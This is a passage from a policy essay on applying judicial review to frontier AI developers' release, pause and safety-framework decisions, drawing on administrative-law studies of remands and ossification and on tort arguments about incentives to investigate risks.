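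Pierce was not persuaded. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a short version of his reply from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, relies on the many experts on particular agencies who consider ossification a serious problem. Both sides could be right if ordinary rules pass easily while the most disputed ones stall. Yackee and Yackee accept that some rules may have stalled, such as the workplace safety agency's failed ergonomics rule. A dispute over whether a frontier model is safe enough to release would be much more like the one over ergonomics than one over park signs.

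### After a remand

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, questioned the usual assumption that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. They followed a sample of remands from the mid-1980s and found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of them. Robin Creyke and John McMillan's *Judicial Review Outcomes* (2004) examined Australian federal cases from 1984 to 1994 and found that the agency later decided in the applicant's favour in about 60% of the cases the applicant had won in court.

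In the most detailed later study, Walker and Saywell obtained the US government's decisions in 213 immigration cases that appeals courts had sent back. The immigrant won at least some of the relief they had sought in 108 cases and lost in 44. The other 61 were still undecided or had ended in some other way, four of them because the person had died. The immigration appeals board discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80% of its decisions. The median case took 1.6 years after it was sent back, and the longest took 9.2.

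These figures show that a remand is often more than a formality. But officials had blacked out much of the text in the immigration cases, more than nine in ten of the immigrants had lawyers, and some won because their circumstances had changed during the delay. All three studies also measure whether the challenger did better. That is nearly all that matters to an immigrant, but a safety decision that changes after a remand may be safer or more dangerous than the original.

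Agencies that write rules seem to get what they want more often. William Jordan's 2000 study examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back. It found that review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals", according to Jotwell, a journal in which scholars review recent research. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) describes a later case. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before it decided to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. The rule stayed in force, and most of the electricity companies that had challenged it wanted to keep it because they had already invested in equipment to comply with it. The EPA reaffirmed its decision to regulate within months, using cost data it already had.

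Jordan's result is reassuring when an agency wants to protect the public, but less so when a developer wants to release a model, because the developer would probably also get its release after supplying a better explanation. The delay might still be useful because it would give testers more time with the model, whereas delaying a safety rule makes the public wait longer for protection.

### A lever for cautious staff

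Review may also change arguments inside an organisation before anyone sues. William Pedersen, a lawyer at the EPA, argued in *Formal Records and Informal Rulemaking* (1975) that close review gives colleagues who care about well-reasoned decisions "a lever with which to move those who do not". An official who wants another month to check a study is easier to overrule if nobody outside the agency will ask about it.

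Pedersen was reporting his own experience, and systematic evidence is thin. Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kerman Calvo found in *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change in Local Authority Public Services in England and Wales* (2010) that councils facing more claims tended to improve afterwards on official measures of performance. Simon Halliday's *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law* (2004) examined how three English councils dealt with homeless people. All three had long experience of being sued, but their staff still made unlawful decisions, partly because budgets were tight and some officials distrusted applicants. A developer's staff would also work under pressure, in their case commercial, but they would make a few large decisions with lawyers at hand, whereas the councils' staff made thousands of small ones.

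Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about negligence. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. If the company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, a disaster bankrupts it either way and it has no reason to choose the safer release. If it pays only when it was careless, the safer choice improves its chance of surviving. The company's general counsel can then argue for better testing in terms the chief executive will understand, and lawyers and compliance staff gain influence over the decision.

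Judicial review would give the counsel much the same argument. A court can set aside a badly reasoned release decision before any damage occurs, regardless of what the company is worth.

### Risks that nobody investigates

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but thinks it has the serious side effect of discouraging developers from investigating risks. Suppose a developer's researchers suspect that a model could help someone make a weapon. If they investigate and the company acts on the result, it can later present the work as proof of care. But the same records would help a victim's lawyer show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew it, which could bring punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that never investigated has no such records. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation not to investigate.

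He considers the problem worse for AI because regulators push many other industries to test their products, while society depends on AI developers to discover dangers that nobody yet understands. He does not assume that companies act only from self-interest, but he would not rely on them to behave better than other manufacturers.

Review of reasons should mostly encourage investigation, because the company has to use the record to defend its decision. In the Larkfield example, the developer would have fared no better by not asking its testers for their views, since a court can also fault a decision-maker for failing to inquire. Review gives companies less reason to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, because a judge cannot easily fault a company for missing a risk that the challenger cannot name either.

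Review could still discourage people from putting concerns in writing. The testers' warning was the best evidence against Larkfield, and a manager who expected a lawsuit might ask testers to raise such doubts by phone. A rule requiring the company to include testers' objections with its reasons would help more if each tester had to sign, because staying silent would then be risky for both the testers and the company.

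The record could also end up in a damages suit, which would bring back the problem Ramakrishnan describes. American law addresses this in aviation by letting crash victims use the facts collected by National Transportation Safety Board investigators as evidence in a claim for damages, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause. A review statute could likewise protect a developer's safety analysis and leave the test results available to victims. Victims would lose some useful evidence, but the developer would have less reason to avoid doing the analysis.

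Ramakrishnan suggests penalties. A company that had harmed someone would pay extra if it had failed to look for the harm or to employ independent investigators, and directors might be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, because the penalties come only after the harm, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate beforehand and let outsiders check that they do.

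### Challenges to a pause

The companies that sued over lead, benzene and asbestos were challenging protective decisions, and a developer's cautious decisions could attract lawsuits too. Suppose Larkfield had listened to its testers and postponed the release for three months. A software firm that had built a product around the new model would lose sales and could prove exactly how much it lost, while someone who feared the release could point only to a small chance of harm.

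Whether a release or a pause is easier to challenge depends on who has standing. If a statute let anyone with a concrete loss sue, pauses would be easier to challenge than releases, and a company's lawyers might advise it to release when in doubt. If only expert safety groups could sue, pauses would be almost immune. An attorney general might challenge either one, depending on whether the state's voters were more worried about AI or about losing business to other states. Competitors that agree to slow down together also risk antitrust suits like the one filed in September.

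A legislature could exempt pauses from review. But a delay can also hurt people, for example when a hospital needs a model that finds security flaws, and a company might describe a commercial delay as a safety measure. Even so, a court that found a pause badly explained would probably only ask for better reasons, since no sensible judge would order the release of a model whose makers thought it dangerous. If claimants could win nothing more, their suits would mainly impose legal costs on cautious companies, and the case for exempting pauses seems stronger. At the least, a developer should be able to stop immediately and write down its reasons later.

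### Rewriting the framework

A developer can also avoid awkward findings by changing its own rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including a model's power to persuade people. The April 2025 version removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its usage policies and other means. A model would no longer breach any threshold in the framework by being dangerously persuasive.

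Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It added regular public reports on the risks of its models but dropped that promise, arguing that the world might be less safe if one careful company stopped while others carried on. That argument is serious, but nobody outside the company could ask a court whether evidence supported it.

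If a statute made such revisions reviewable, a company would have to explain them as an American agency must explain a change of policy. This could produce something like ossification within companies. A developer that knew it would have to defend weakening a commitment might promise less from the start, much as the road-safety agency turned to recalls when its standards kept losing in court. It might also move its riskiest work into categories the statute did not cover, for instance by calling a new model an update. A legislature could limit both problems by fixing the minimum contents of a framework and defining reviewable decisions by what a model can do, whatever the company calls it.

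The duty to explain should also apply mainly when a company loosens its framework. A company should be able to tighten its framework immediately, but it could be required to publish its reasons for loosening it some weeks before the change takes effect. California now allows companies to publish their reasons up to thirty days after a change. Companies will dispute which changes count as loosening, especially when a revision removes some commitments and adds others, as Anthropic's did. A workable test would be whether the company has removed a condition on its own conduct, whatever reporting it has promised in exchange.
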